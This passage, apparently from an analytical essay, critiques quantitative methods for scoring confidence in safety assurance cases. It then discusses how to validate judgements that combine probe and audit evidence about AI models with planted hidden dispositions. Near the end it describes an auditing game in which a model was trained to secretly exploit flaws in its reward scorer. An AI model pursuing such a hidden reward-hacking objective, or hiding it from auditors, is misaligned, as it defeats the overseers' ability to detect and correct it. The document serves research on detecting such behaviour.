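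Multiplying likelihood ratios can hide a bad result too. Suppose ten clean tests each favour safety by 1.5 to 1, and the probe from the running example raises a flag, which counts 8 to 1 against safety. If all the tests are independent, the combined evidence favours safety by 7.2 to 1, and the probability of $H$ falls from 10% to 1.5%. If the ten clean tests provide only as much evidence as 2.5 independent ones, the combined evidence counts 2.9 to 1 against safety, and the probability rises to 24%. The flag deserves investigation in either case.

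Averages also depend on how engineers divide up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one without changing the system or its evidence. They report that the score for the top claim dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, which would make the argument unacceptable. However, they appear to have divided the sum by 21 instead of 3. The correct score is 0.555, and the uncertainty is 0.075 instead of the reported 0.868, so the argument would still pass the rough test they inferred from the original paper. Their objection is weaker but still holds, because merging hazards on paper should not change the score by 0.21.

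### Distrusting the list of hazards

Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. The argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This is convincing only if A and B are the only significant hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed the confidence that the list is complete and left everything else alone:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
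|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Somebody who is almost certain that the engineers missed a significant hazard should not be 86% confident in the system. The cause is one conditional probability table, which Zhao and colleagues themselves call "very arbitrary". If $p$ is the confidence that the list is complete and $r$ is the probability that information about missing hazards is obtainable, the table leads to

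$$P(\text{safe})=0.9\times\big(1-0.2\,r\,(1-p)\big)$$

An incomplete list therefore cannot reduce confidence below 72%. The published results require $r$ = 20%, but the listed input is 85%. Using 85% would lower the confidence in the last row further, to 74.7%, which is still far too high.

The manual of the SERENE project, an earlier effort to apply Bayesian networks to safety, contains a network that fails because it leaves out a dependence. The network treats how often a system fails and how severe its failures are as separate variables, then calculates safety from both. Graydon and Holloway built two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. In the first system the most severe failure is among the rarest, and in the second it is the most common. If risk is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its severity, the second system is about a million times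 as risky. The network gives both systems the same result because it doesn't record which severity belongs to which frequency.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their own method, Assurance 2.0, is not susceptible to these counterexamples. They respond to the types of counterexample that recur across several methods.

They concede that their formulas are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many strong ones. If confidence is 95% for each of 19 equally important hazards and 5% for a twentieth, the average is 90.5%. They reply that nobody would calculate this average, because assessors would already have rejected the weak subclaim as untrue, and with it every claim above it. They give the same answer for the case with contrary operating records, since developers must resolve any such defeater first. Both replies work only because the logical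 check comes before the calculation.

The check helps less when a subclaim is doubtful but acceptable. Suppose assessors accept the weakest subclaim at 70% confidence. The average is then 94%, but confidence that the engineers have dealt with every hazard cannot exceed 70%, however the subclaims depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities help because they reveal weakly supported subclaims that logic alone would miss. This is true if a reader examines the figure for each subclaim, but the average alone would not reveal the problem.

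Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about dividing up hazards uses two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally and a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. But confidence in each tenth would have to fall to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%, and nothing guarantees that. Their weighted formula provides a better answer, because if the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced, the result stays at 72.5% even with confidence in each at 95%.

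Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite fault. In Graydon and Holloway's example with 20 hazards, assessors are certain that engineers have dealt with four, have very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The method still gives very low confidence in the whole system because it multiplies the values. Bloomfield and Rushby agree. They gave up their own product rule for general use because it has the same fault, but they still find it useful for drawing attention to weak subclaims.

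The hazard-list example is the only case where their arithmetic also works without the logical check. They treat the completeness of the list as a side claim and multiply by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the other claims, this gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. For the pessimistic case, they misquote NASA's 0.1% as 0.01% and get 0.009% instead of 0.09%. Even the corrected figure may be too low, since a system can be safe when its hazard list is incomplete, but an error in that direction is cautious.

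None of this shows that the surviving numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on a method's proposers and suggest three tests. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Different acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar results. Systems given higher confidence should have fewer accidents. A method that always gave medium confidence would pass the first test, so repeatability is not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply discusses examples and gives no results from such tests.

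### What practitioners use

Interviews with 19 practitioners, reported in 2024, suggest that people who work with assurance cases commonly have concerns about quantitative methods of assessing confidence. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods, and the methods they used most often were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist.

Practitioners also described obstacles to using any confidence assessment method. The methods take extra work and come with too little guidance. Their results can be subjective and hard to interpret, and practitioners were unsure whether to trust the methods themselves. These doubts also apply to qualitative methods. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that their own verbal grades were not directly useful.

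Nineteen interviews cannot show how widespread these views are, and a preference for peer review does not show that it is accurate. Graydon and Holloway nevertheless argue that an unproven number may be riskier than an unproven verbal judgement, because readers may trust the number more.

### Checking the people who supply probabilities

A sound formula still needs good inputs, and many of them come from experts. In Roger Cooke's "classical model" of structured expert judgement, the analyst first tests the experts on calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a median estimate, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

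These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in proportions $p$ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the observed proportions over $N$ questions are $s$, the calibration score is

$$C=P\Big(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\Big)$$

An expert's calibration score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With 20 questions, one true answer should fall below the expert's lowest value and one above the highest. If four fall on each side, the expert's ranges are too narrow and the score is about 0.006. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. The analyst weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls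 below a threshold.

Suitable questions are hard to find in AI safety. Analysts could ask experts how many of 40 planted dispositions a new probe will miss, then run the probe and score the answers. This would test the experts' judgement about probes and planted dispositions, but not directly their judgement about how often ordinary training produces a hidden disposition, which is the 10% prior in the running example.

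Language models need the same checks, using questions whose answers cannot have appeared in their training data. Barrett and colleagues checked their panel on forecasting questions of this kind, but good calibration there may not carry over to defeaters in a safety case. Agreement with experts is a weaker check. In Murray and colleagues' study of cyber misuse, Claude's probabilities were close to the specialists' on average, but nobody knew the true values, so both could have been wrong.

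### Testing the combined judgement

To validate a method for combining evidence, researchers would need many models with planted dispositions and similar models without them. Without knowing which models were which, teams would estimate the probability that each had the disposition, first from the behavioural evidence alone, then from the internal evidence alone, and then from both. Several teams should assess the same models independently to show whether the method is repeatable.

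The researchers would then score the probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score, the average of $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the model has the disposition and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and teams get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

Suppose that 10% of the models have the disposition, as in the running example, and that the two tests share misses as described earlier. The expected scores are:

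| Basis for the stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| The 10% prior, with no tests | 0.090 |
| Probe alone | 0.062 |
| Audit alone | 0.056 |
| Both tests, wrongly assuming independent misses | 0.0382 |
| Both tests, with the correct joint miss rate | 0.0376 |

Using both tests is clearly better than using one, and a study of roughly 220 models would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement over the audit alone. Wrongly assuming independence hardly affects the score, so detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 6,000 models. But after two clean results, the same assumption halves the probability of $H$, which is enough to wrongly pass a 1% threshold.

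A good average score would therefore not show that a team had handled dependence correctly. Planting the disposition in half the models and using a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would reduce the number of models needed to about 1,300. Counting joint misses directly would need only about 75 bad models. A validation study should use both methods.

An auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025 has some features of this design. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

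The game tested combined judgement in one sense, because the teams could use several techniques together. But its outcome was whether a team identified the objective, so it cannot show whether a stated probability of 1% would have been justified. The game also used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often such teams would accuse a harmless model. Even the success rate is uncertain, since three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. The comparisons by Hollinsworth and colleagues covered more models but scored each detection method separately.
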